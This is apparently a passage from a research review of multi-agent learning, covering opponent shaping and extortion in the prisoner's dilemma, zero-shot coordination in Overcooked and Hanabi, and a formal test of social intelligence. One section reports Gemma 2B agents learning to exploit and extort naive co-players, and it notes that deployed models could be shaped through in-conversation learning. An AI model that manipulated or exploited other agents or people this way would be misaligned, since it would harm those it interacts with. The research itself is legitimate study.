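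They then tried CleanUp-lite, in which two players harvest apples that grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. When paired with each other, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the earlier rules did.

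### Learning within a single game

All these methods separate agents that update quickly from agents that observe those updates over many episodes. Weis and colleagues asked whether one agent could play both roles. A recurrent network can adapt during a game by changing its hidden state while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. This fast learning could make the agent open to extortion, while slower changes to its weights could teach it to extort others.

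Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues used. Each learner played half its games against another learner. In the other half, it faced a memory-one strategy like those in the LOLA experiments, with each of its five probabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told whom they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

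Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. The first was Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard method in which the network chooses actions and also estimates its future reward, *V*. In the simplest form, the advantage of an action is

*r* + *γV*(next history) − *V*(current history).

A2C never explicitly predicts the co-player's next move.

The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), does. Its network first learns from 200,000 games between random memory-one players to predict actions, observations and rewards. The agent then repeats the following steps for 30 phases:

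1. For each possible action *a* after a history *x*, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, including the co-player's replies, and estimates the total reward *Q*(*x*, *a*).
2. It picks its action from the network's predictions of its own behaviour, *p*(*a* | *x*), reweighted by exp(*βQ*(*x*, *a*)) as described earlier.
3. After 20,000 games, a newly initialised network trains on the games from this phase and all earlier ones.

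With *β* = 0.01, each phase changes behaviour only slightly. If the network assigns each of two actions a 50% probability and one has an estimated reward 10 points higher, the agent chooses that action 52.5% of the time. The next network learns to predict this better behaviour, and the next phase improves on it.

Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with other learners, on average over 10 random seeds, so cooperation in this game did not require agents to predict the co-player explicitly. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected once they had identified a random strategy that did not reciprocate.

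### Testing the mechanism one step at a time

To check the explanation, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one strategies. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, the agent moved towards a best response during the game.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new PPI agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and took the larger share of the reward, but it earned only about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. The corresponding A2C agent earned about 1.25, close to the 9/7 (about 1.29) that a fixed strategy with an extortion factor of 3 would earn from a co-player that always cooperated. The A2C agent's play was irregular, though, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

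Finally, they trained two of the extortioners against each other. Within a game, each drew more cooperation out of the other, and weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. The PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. This last stage is therefore less reliable for A2C than for PPI, although A2C agents did learn to cooperate in the full mixed pool.

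### Why knowing the co-player led to defection

Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of the set-up. In the first, they told the agents whom they were facing. At the start of a game against a memory-one strategy, the agent received that strategy's exact probabilities. Against another learner, it received a row of zeros. In the second, learners trained only against another learner, with no random strategies. In both, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

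As in the LOLA experiments, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when its co-player cooperates. Cooperating therefore raises its total score only if this leads the co-player to cooperate, on average, for more than half an extra round later in the game.

An agent that is not told whether its co-player is a random strategy or a learner has to treat the co-player's early moves as evidence and adjust to them, which lets the co-player influence it. If the co-player cooperates conditionally, the agent may infer that cooperation earns more reward and cooperate for many of the remaining rounds.

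An agent given the label has less reason to learn from the moves, because it already has the exact probabilities of any memory-one strategy it meets. The row of zeros also lets it use a separate policy against learners, trained only in games against them. The label therefore splits the mixed pool into two parts, and the part with only learners resembles the second ablation. If neither learner adapts much during the game, neither gains by cooperating.

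This is consistent with the rule that extra information cannot hurt an agent whose co-players are fixed, because both learners had labels throughout training, which changed what each learned to do. In Chicken, Ann lost because Bob could rely on her to respond to his commitment, whereas in this game both learners gain from being responsive because it gives each a reason to cooperate.

The ablations leave some doubt about why cooperation was lost. The labels revealed both how each random strategy would behave and whether the co-player was a learner. Labels that revealed only whether the co-player was a learner would show whether separating the two groups is enough to destroy cooperation. For PPI, the second ablation also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so the loss of cooperation could come partly from a worse starting point. The A2C agents had no such initial training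 and also defected, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from one two-player, two-action game in which it is always clear whether a move is cooperative. The random strategies vary widely and some of them reciprocate, so an agent gains by working out which one it has met. A pool made up mostly of constant defectors would reward little besides defection. Weis and colleagues did not establish how much variety is needed, or whether a different share of games against learners would work as well.

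Their theory does not guarantee cooperation either. They define a predictive equilibrium as a state in which no agent could predict better, given the behaviour that the agents' current predictions produce. They prove that under certain conditions there is at least a local version, in which small changes to a network would not improve its predictions. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, agents can predict each other accurately and still always defect.

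Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to large pretrained models, which already learn in context and are trained on varied behaviour. Their network was small, with a hidden state of 128 numbers, and did not use language.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested long-horizon shaping with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Both players were copies of this model, and each chose a move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of each outcome. It could therefore observe the effects of its co-player's learning but not the co-player's weights or learning rule.

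The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The co-player in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, and the one in matching pennies would have averaged 0 by flipping a coin. As with M-FOS, the shaper exploited the fact that a co-player learning from reward may not find its best response. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady while its co-player went on cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation further. Co-players that started out less cooperative needed encouragement for longer but ended up almost as badly off. An ordinary learner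 that received a summary of the current episode did not achieve the same results, so the extra information in the prompt was not enough by itself.

In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, whereas the shaper consistently led its co-player to hunt the stag, which served both players' interests. The researchers also produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The shaper then received a reward of 5.88 and its co-player 2.86.

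These experiments support the first step of Meulemans and colleagues' account, in which a shaper extorts a naive learner. They do not test the second step, because they never pair two shapers. The players could not exchange messages, and the shaping worked through repeated updates to the co-player's weights. A deployed model with fixed weights could be shaped this way only through what it learns during the conversation, as in Weis and colleagues' games.

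## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners: Overcooked and Hanabi

Partners who share every reward can still fail to cooperate, even though they have nothing to gain by extorting each other. Agents that train together often develop habits that work only with their training partners. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating, without prior agreement, with a partner never met in training. Researchers usually test it through cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method. If an agent scores much higher in self-play, with its own training partner, than in cross-play, it depends on that partner.

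### Two perfect conventions that score zero

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

Suppose one pair of agents trains together and settles on lever 3, while another pair settles on lever 7. Both pairs score 1, the maximum. If an agent from the first pair then plays with an agent from the second, they choose different levers and score 0 every time, even though each is playing a best response to the partner it trained with. Levers 3 and 7 are equivalent under the rules, so chance decided which convention each pair learned.

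Agents that have not trained together do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out from the rules. If each picks one of the other nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents trained together through self-play never settle on the 0.9 lever, because they can earn more by both choosing another one.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, builds this reasoning into training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping levers 3 and 7. If *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) is the expected total reward of two policies, self-play maximises *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), while Other-Play maximises

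E*φ*[ *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) ],

where *φ* is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each agent trains in its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then meets partners who pull any of the nine equal levers, and earns 0.11. Pulling the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9.

### Overcooked and a model of human play

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Both see the whole kitchen. At each step, a cook moves, waits or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The kitchens pose different challenges. In Forced Coordination, for example, neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone.

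Carroll and colleagues argued that training an agent through self-play is riskier when it will cooperate with people than when it will compete against them. In their competitive example, a player who plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, a player who counts on a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

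Researchers recorded about 16 games of Overcooked between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of these games to imitate human play, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent with this imitator as its partner. The agent had no separate model of its partner, but it learned a policy that suited the imitator's way of playing.

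Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitator scored higher than two agents trained without human data, one in self-play and the other in a population of agents. In the other two kitchens, it scored about as well as the better of those agents.

The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited there while their human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, they acted as if everyone would go round in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

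The imitator also predicted people's actions much better than the self-play agents did, so better prediction and higher reward went together. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning agent with a second imitator standing in for a person. The planner did well when it had an exact model of this partner, but when it used the first imitator as an approximate model, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

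The advantage was smaller with people than with simulated partners, probably because people adapt. For example, they learned to stay out of a corner that the self-play agents kept walking through. The imitator also plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so the advantage may come simply from training in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later experiments have made it more plausible.

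### Diverse partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents independently, and save a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to earn as much as possible with all of them.

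Agents from different training runs follow different conventions, and copies saved early in training play badly, as human beginners might. Because these partners never adapt, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

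The unskilled partners were essential. With a simulated human partner, the agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with the finished copies. With a partner that acted at random, the same restriction reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement.

In Overcooked, training with diverse partners can replace training with a simple human model. Human data may be more useful than this comparison suggests, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to train the imitator. They suggested combining the two approaches.

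A varied pool of training partners can still fail to represent what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had all tried to maximise the official score, so none had shown such a preference. The proposed remedy, hidden-utility self-play, adds partners with their own preferences to the pool.

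*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead sought partners with different conventions. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the average score with an expert human partner in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045). This result is encouraging, but the study was small and the result applies to only one kitchen layout.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

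Agents that have not trained together can fail in Overcooked even if their plans are compatible. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch plates only from the dispenser may stop working when its partner leaves plates on the counters. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the failure in cross-play comes from such unfamiliar situations.

They paired independently trained agents, recorded the situations that arose, and used these as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so agents from different runs had no chance to agree on a convention. The table shows average scores for ten agents.

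| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents already cooperated well with strangers in two kitchens. Training from varied starting points nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the score with strangers in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked mainly tests how well agents handle unfamiliar situations and is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

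That may go slightly too far for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Agents there can go round in either direction, so they have to choose a convention. But the result weakens the argument that agents need a good model of human play, since training on more varied situations recovers much of the loss without one.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which coordination is harder to avoid. Only one cook can see which recipe the team must make, so the other has to learn it from the first cook's behaviour, from a button that displays the recipe but carries a penalty, or from whether a delivery succeeds. In one kitchen where delivery results are the only reliable clue, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 points with their own partner and −81 with strangers. Varied starts raised the score with strangers to −55, Other-Play to −3 and Fictitious Co-Play to 6. Agents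 would have to work out a code with each new partner during the game, and none of these methods taught them to do so reliably.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi's rules give players private information, since they see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players work together to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, scoring one point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use one of a limited supply of hint tokens. A hint identifies every card of a chosen colour or number in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card out of order.

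A hint of "green" identifies the green cards. If the players have agreed to give colour hints only for cards that are ready to play, it also means "play this card". Such conventions save hints, and self-play agents develop many of them. Hu and colleagues (2020) found an agent that used one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run treated the same hint as "play your second card".

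*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) gave agents explicit beliefs about the cards. Each agent estimates its own hand. For example, if a hint has marked a card as red, and the only red cards unaccounted for are two 3s, two 4s and a 5, the card is a red 3 with probability 2/5. The agent then uses its most likely hand to estimate what its partner believes about the partner's own cards.

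The agent also earns an extra reward when its partner's estimated beliefs move closer to the truth. For each of the partner's cards *c*, this reward is

*D*(*c*, belief before) − *D*(*c*, belief after),

where *D* measures the distance between the real card and the estimated belief. A hint that reveals a lot therefore earns more than one that repeats what the partner already knows.

In two-player games, agents with both kinds of belief averaged 21.43 points, compared with 20.64 for a standard reinforcement learning agent. With five players, the scores were 18.49 and 15.26. The nested beliefs brought no improvement without the extra reward, so the gain depended on encouraging informative hints and not just on representing what a partner believes. When the extra reward was weighted too heavily, scores fell sharply, perhaps because agents used up their hints instead of building the stacks.

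All these scores come from self-play. Fuchs and colleagues did not test whether their agents' hints made sense to a stranger.

### Other-Play with agents and people

Swapping colours leaves Hanabi's rules unchanged, so Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play by shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training. This prevents the agents from giving a hint of "red" a private meaning that a hint of "blue" lacks.

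They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Some of the agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict how well the agents will play with unfamiliar partners. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encourages agents to act on the information they have about their cards.

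Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. In games played with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better than the self-play agent in 15 of 20 cases and worse in 3.

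The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents from other training runs that differed only in their random seed. A good cross-play score with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with people.

Other-Play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change this rule, but an unfamiliar partner has no reason to guess it.

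### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) went further and stopped agents from reading intentions into a partner's past moves. The method starts with a policy *π*₀, usually a random one, and trains a policy *π*₁. The agent interprets past moves as if the players had followed *π*₀, but expects everyone to follow *π*₁ from now on.

Let *h* be what the agent has seen and done so far, and let *τ* be a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The update works as follows:

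1. Calculate *B*₀(*τ* | *h*), the probability of each full history if all past moves came from *π*₀.
2. Estimate the value of each action *a* if everyone follows *π*₁ afterwards:

*Q*(*a* | *h*) = Σ *B*₀(*τ* | *h*) · [*R*(*s*, *a*) + E *V*₁(*τ′*)],

where the sum runs over the possible histories, *s* is the state that *τ* leads to, *V*₁ is the expected future reward under *π*₁, and *τ′* is the history after the action.

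3. Choose actions with probabilities

*π*₁(*a* | *h*) = exp(*Q*(*a* | *h*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*a′* | *h*)/*T*),

where a smaller temperature *T* makes the agent favour the best action more strongly.

If *π*₀ is random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing about the partner's reasons. The hint's literal content is still informative, because a card that a random player points out as green is green. Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it uses only this literal information.

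They also proved that *π*₀ and *T* determine *π*₁ uniquely. In principle, independent training runs therefore produce the same policy, and agents from different runs cooperate as well as agents trained together. The proof applies only when players take turns. In a simultaneous game like the one with levers, different runs can settle on different conventions unless the designers impose an order on the moves.

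### Why dropping an inference helps

A small game shows why an agent can gain by ignoring its partner's intentions. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

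Self-play agents use the light as a free code and earn 10. In some runs "on" means cat, and in others it means dog. Two agents from different runs therefore earn either 10 or −10, and average about 0.

With Off-Belief Learning, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he declines and earns 0.5. Alice expects this, so she compares 0.5 for using the light with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier. Agents from all ten training runs did this and earned 5 when paired with each other.

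If Bob instead trusts the light, and his partner shares his code with probability *p*, the team averages

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This exceeds 5 only if *p* is above 75%, so reading a partner's intentions helps when the partner is likely to share the convention behind the inference. With a stranger, who is equally likely to use either code, it lowers the team's score by 5 points on average.

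Level-k reasoning does not find this solution. Off-Belief Learning treats only past moves as random, but a level-k player one step above random expects its partner's future moves to be random too. Alice therefore sees no point in showing Bob the pet and ends the game for 1 point.

The method can also restore inferences one level at a time. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its *π*₀, so a level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a sensible player who shares useful facts. For instance, if a partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Agents from different runs start from nearly the same level-1 policy, so they learn nearly the same inferences.

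The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate people's games on an online platform.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
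| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores about three points lower in self-play, but its score barely drops when it is paired with agents from other training runs. By level 4, the self-play score has recovered and the cross-play score is the highest in the table. Inferring a partner's reasons is therefore useful in Hanabi, as long as both players' inferences begin from the same starting point.

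Deeper reasoning did not help with every partner. The score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4 with an agent that mostly gives number hints, but rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with one that mostly gives colour hints.

Clone Bot may be a poor substitute for human partners in situations its training games did not cover. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced stronger substitutes, which combine imitation of human games with reinforcement learning that keeps their play human-like. Researchers can test their agents with these bots but cannot train with them, because the organisers keep the bots and most of the human data private.

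### Inferring a human partner's goal

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested explicit theory of mind with people, in their own version of Overcooked. Their agents were planners that received the recipe and rewards in advance and did no learning. The version without theory of mind chose its next subtask, such as chopping an onion or serving a soup, from the value of the subtask and the distance to it. The other version also inferred its partner's subtask *g* from the partner's last action *a* in situation *s*:

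*P*(*g* | *a*, *s*) = *P*(*a* | *g*, *s*) *P*(*g* | *s*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *g′*, *s*) *P*(*g′* | *s*).

Suppose the partner is equally likely to want an onion or a plate. If it would step left with probability 0.9 to get an onion and 0.3 to get a plate, then a step left raises the probability that it wants an onion from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the agent and its partner want the same subtask and the partner is closer, the agent leaves it to the partner and plans something else.

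Of the study's 111 participants, 27 played with the plain planner, 28 with the theory-of-mind planner and 56 in human pairs. Theory of mind raised the score of human-agent teams by an average of 121.8 points per game (95% confidence interval 69.7 to 173.9). For comparison, a soup served as soon as the order appears is worth 150 points. Human pairs still scored highest. Theory of mind helped most in kitchens where subtasks were far apart and two cooks heading for the same one wasted more steps.

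The two planners differed only in whether they anticipated the human partner's goal, so this is direct evidence that doing so can raise reward. However, the plain planner did not account for its partner's plans at all. Lim and colleagues note that their decision rule amounts to a simple heuristic of leaving a task to whoever is closer. They did not test an agent that used only distances, so it is unclear how much the Bayesian inference contributed.

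### Learning to predict the wrong partner

Agents can also practise prediction as an extra training task. In the University of Stuttgart master's thesis *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer (2023) trained Overcooked agents to predict up to three things about their partner: its next goal, its next action and the internal activity of its network. The table shows each agent's average score with its own training partner and with the other three types of agent.

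| Predictions added to self-play | Asymmetric Advantages: own partner | Asymmetric Advantages: others | Many Orders: own partner | Many Orders: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 187.7 | 204.4 | 105.5 | 86.7 |
| Goal | 192.9 | 174.4 | 109.6 | 48.3 |
| Goal and action | 224.3 | 157.7 | 115.8 | 58.7 |
| Goal, action and network activity | 308.3 | 177.3 | 129.6 | 75.2 |

Each added prediction raised the score with the agent's own partner, but every version with predictions did worse with other agents than the version without them. The agents had learned to anticipate one particular partner. In Hanabi, by contrast, predicting the state of one's own cards improved cross-play, perhaps because facts about the cards do not depend on who the partner is.

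Ruhdorfer then added the same tasks to methods that train with diverse partners. One of these, maximum entropy population-based training, rewards the partners for behaving differently from each other. Adding all three predictions to this method raised the average score with other agents from 185.0 to 271.5 in Many Orders, but only from 426.4 to 432.4 in Asymmetric Advantages. With scripted partners that kept repeating one job, the average over both kitchens rose from 204.7 to 307.2.

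Agents trained with hidden-utility self-play and prediction tasks did better with unfamiliar partners than a published agent in Asymmetric Advantages, but much worse in Many Orders. Their training partners also differed from the published agent's, so the prediction tasks may not explain either difference. Ruhdorfer tested these agents only with artificial partners. Still, Ruhdorfer suggests that practising prediction helps with unfamiliar partners only if the training partners are varied enough. Similarly, Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents learned more about their partners when they trained with several.

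### Choosing a strategy from inferred intentions

Training one agent with many partners can produce a compromise that suits none of them especially well. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead trained several specialists and let the agent choose between them during play:

1. They train a pool of partners with different preferences and group together those that cooperate well with one another.
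2. For each group, they train a specialist policy to cooperate with its members.
3. They train one network per group to predict its members' intentions, such as picking up an onion, and another network to do so for partners from any group.
4. During play, the agent compares the general network's predictions about the new partner with those of each group's network. It then uses the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest.

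The researchers tested this in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten unfamiliar partners. On average, the agent scored higher than a single agent trained with the whole pool. It matched or beat that agent in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Performance fell when the researchers removed the selection step, so having several specialists was not enough. In the hardest kitchen, the advantage grew with the number of training partners.

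Scores were only slightly higher when the networks predicted the partner's intention, from 44 possibilities, than when they predicted its next movement or interaction, from six basic actions.

Ni and colleagues also measured how often each method chose the same action as the agent that had originally trained with the unfamiliar partner. A rival method that selects specialists by Bayesian updating matched that agent's actions more often but earned less reward. Some mistakes reduce the reward far more than others, so counting correct choices does not show which agent cooperates best. The tests included no human partners.

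## A formal test of social intelligence that measures the benefit of anticipation

In all these experiments the researchers chose the games and the co-players, so an agent's score depends on those choices as well as on its ability. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) tries to make the choices explicit. It defines social intelligence for any kind of agent, lists properties that a game needs in order to test it, and checks five games against the list. One of these properties, the anticipation benefit, measures how much an agent gains by anticipating others.

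### Social intelligence as expected reward

Psychologists often test social intelligence with tasks such as choosing the right emotion for a face. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that such tasks do not follow from any definition of social intelligence, and that many suit only one species. They define it instead as the reward an agent can expect across a range of environments that contain other agents:

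*S*(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) · *w*(*i*) · *w*(*l*) · *Rᵢ*(*μ*, *l*, *π*).

Here *π* is the agent under test, *μ* is an environment, *i* is the agent's seat in it (predator or prey, for example), and *l* is a line-up of agents filling the other seats. *Rᵢ* is the agent's average reward per step, and the weights *w* set how much each environment, seat and line-up counts. An agent that is outgoing and generous but earns little has low social intelligence by this definition.

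The sum may cover infinitely many cases, so an actual test uses a finite sample. The tester also has to choose the co-players, which is circular because judging how demanding a group of co-players is requires already knowing how socially intelligent they are. One proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, starts with very simple agents and repeatedly gives more weight to those that score well among the others.

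### Whether the co-players matter

Putting several agents in one environment does not make it social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in two separate, identical mazes, each receiving the average of their two rewards. The rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent can affect what the other does. They therefore propose two checks, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Action dependency** measures how often an agent behaves differently when the tester changes its co-players.
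- **Reward dependency** measures how often the agent's average reward differs when the tester changes its co-players.

An agent's reward can depend on the other player even when its actions do not, and the reverse is also possible. A player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma never changes its behaviour, but it earns more against a cooperator than against another defector. In matching pennies, a matcher that copies its opponent's last move plays heads against an opponent that always plays heads, and tails against one that always plays tails. Its behaviour differs between the two games, but it wins almost every round of both. Copying is enough for full action dependency, so a high value is not evidence that an agent has a theory of mind.

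Both values also depend heavily on the line-ups. If all the available co-players behave identically, both are 0 for every agent in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good choice of co-players can guarantee a high reward dependency. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the game's payoffs so that a lone defector receives 1, mutual cooperation gives 1/3 each, mutual defection gives −1/3 each, and a lone cooperator receives −1. Any agent then receives at least 1/3 a round against a constant cooperator and at most −1/3 against a constant defector. No choice of co-players can guarantee a high reward dependency in matching pennies, because an agent that flips a fair coin averages 0 against everyone.

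### The two formulas

The anticipation benefit compares an agent's reward with a given co-player to its reward with one that acts randomly. The idea is that an agent can exploit or support a co-player whose behaviour has a pattern, which random behaviour lacks. For instance, a predator that can predict its prey should do better against ordinary prey than against prey that moves randomly.

Let *R*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂) be the first agent's average reward when it plays with the second, and let *ρ* be an agent that picks every action with equal probability. When the two agents compete, the first agent's benefit is

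½ [ *R*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂) − *R*₁(*π*₁, *ρ*) ].

When they are on the same team, the formula compares their joint reward with what each earns beside a random partner:

¼ [ *R*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂) + *R*₂(*π*₁, *π*₂) − *R*₁(*π*₁, *ρ*) − *R*₂(*ρ*, *π*₂) ].

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the factors of ½ and ¼ keep the results in that range too. If several co-players are available, the measure uses whichever gives the tested agent the largest benefit. It then averages over the tested agents and the seats.

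Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call a formal account of anticipation "very elusive" and present both formulas as approximations. But when they summarize the measure, they describe a value of 1 as perfect anticipation and −1 as a complete failure to anticipate.

### Results for five games

For each game, they looked for the lowest and highest benefit that any choice of tested agents and co-players could produce, so the ranges describe the games, not the ability of any particular agent. They proved the values for the first three games and informally estimated those for Pac-Man and RoboCup, a robot football competition.

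| Game | Competitive benefit | Cooperative benefit | Main objection to the game as a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pennies | −1/2 to 1/2 | Undefined | Involves only competition |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2/3 to 2/3 | Undefined | Has no cooperation within a team |
| Predator-prey | −1 to 1/2 | −1 to 1 | Cannot distinguish highly capable agents |
| Pac-Man | Some gain from anticipating | Almost the full range | Cannot distinguish highly capable agents |
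| RoboCup | Large gains and losses | Almost the full range | Also tests other skills, such as predicting a ball's path |

The cooperative benefit is undefined in the first two games because it requires two players who can work together as a team or against a third team. Players belong to the same team only if they always receive identical rewards. The prisoner's dilemma therefore counts as a contest between two one-player teams, even when both players cooperate in every round. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that giving both players the average of their two rewards would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a team game.

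The paper's version of predator-prey takes place on a 4 by 4 grid with some blocked squares. The prey starts in one corner and three predators start in the others. The predators have six moves to catch it. Well-coordinated predators always catch the prey within five, whatever it does, so the game cannot show whether one excellent team is better than another. Anticipating opponents helps the predators but not the prey, and the competitive benefit, which averages over both roles, reaches only 1/2.

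The cooperative benefit reaches 1 because replacing one predator with a random agent almost always lets the prey escape. To reach −1, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo constructed a team whose members all head for the wrong square unless they notice one of them moving at random, in which case they go to the prey's square. Such a team catches the prey only when a random agent joins it. They warn that the cooperative formula may not work for teams of more than two, such as the three predators here, since a single random member can ruin everyone else's coordination.

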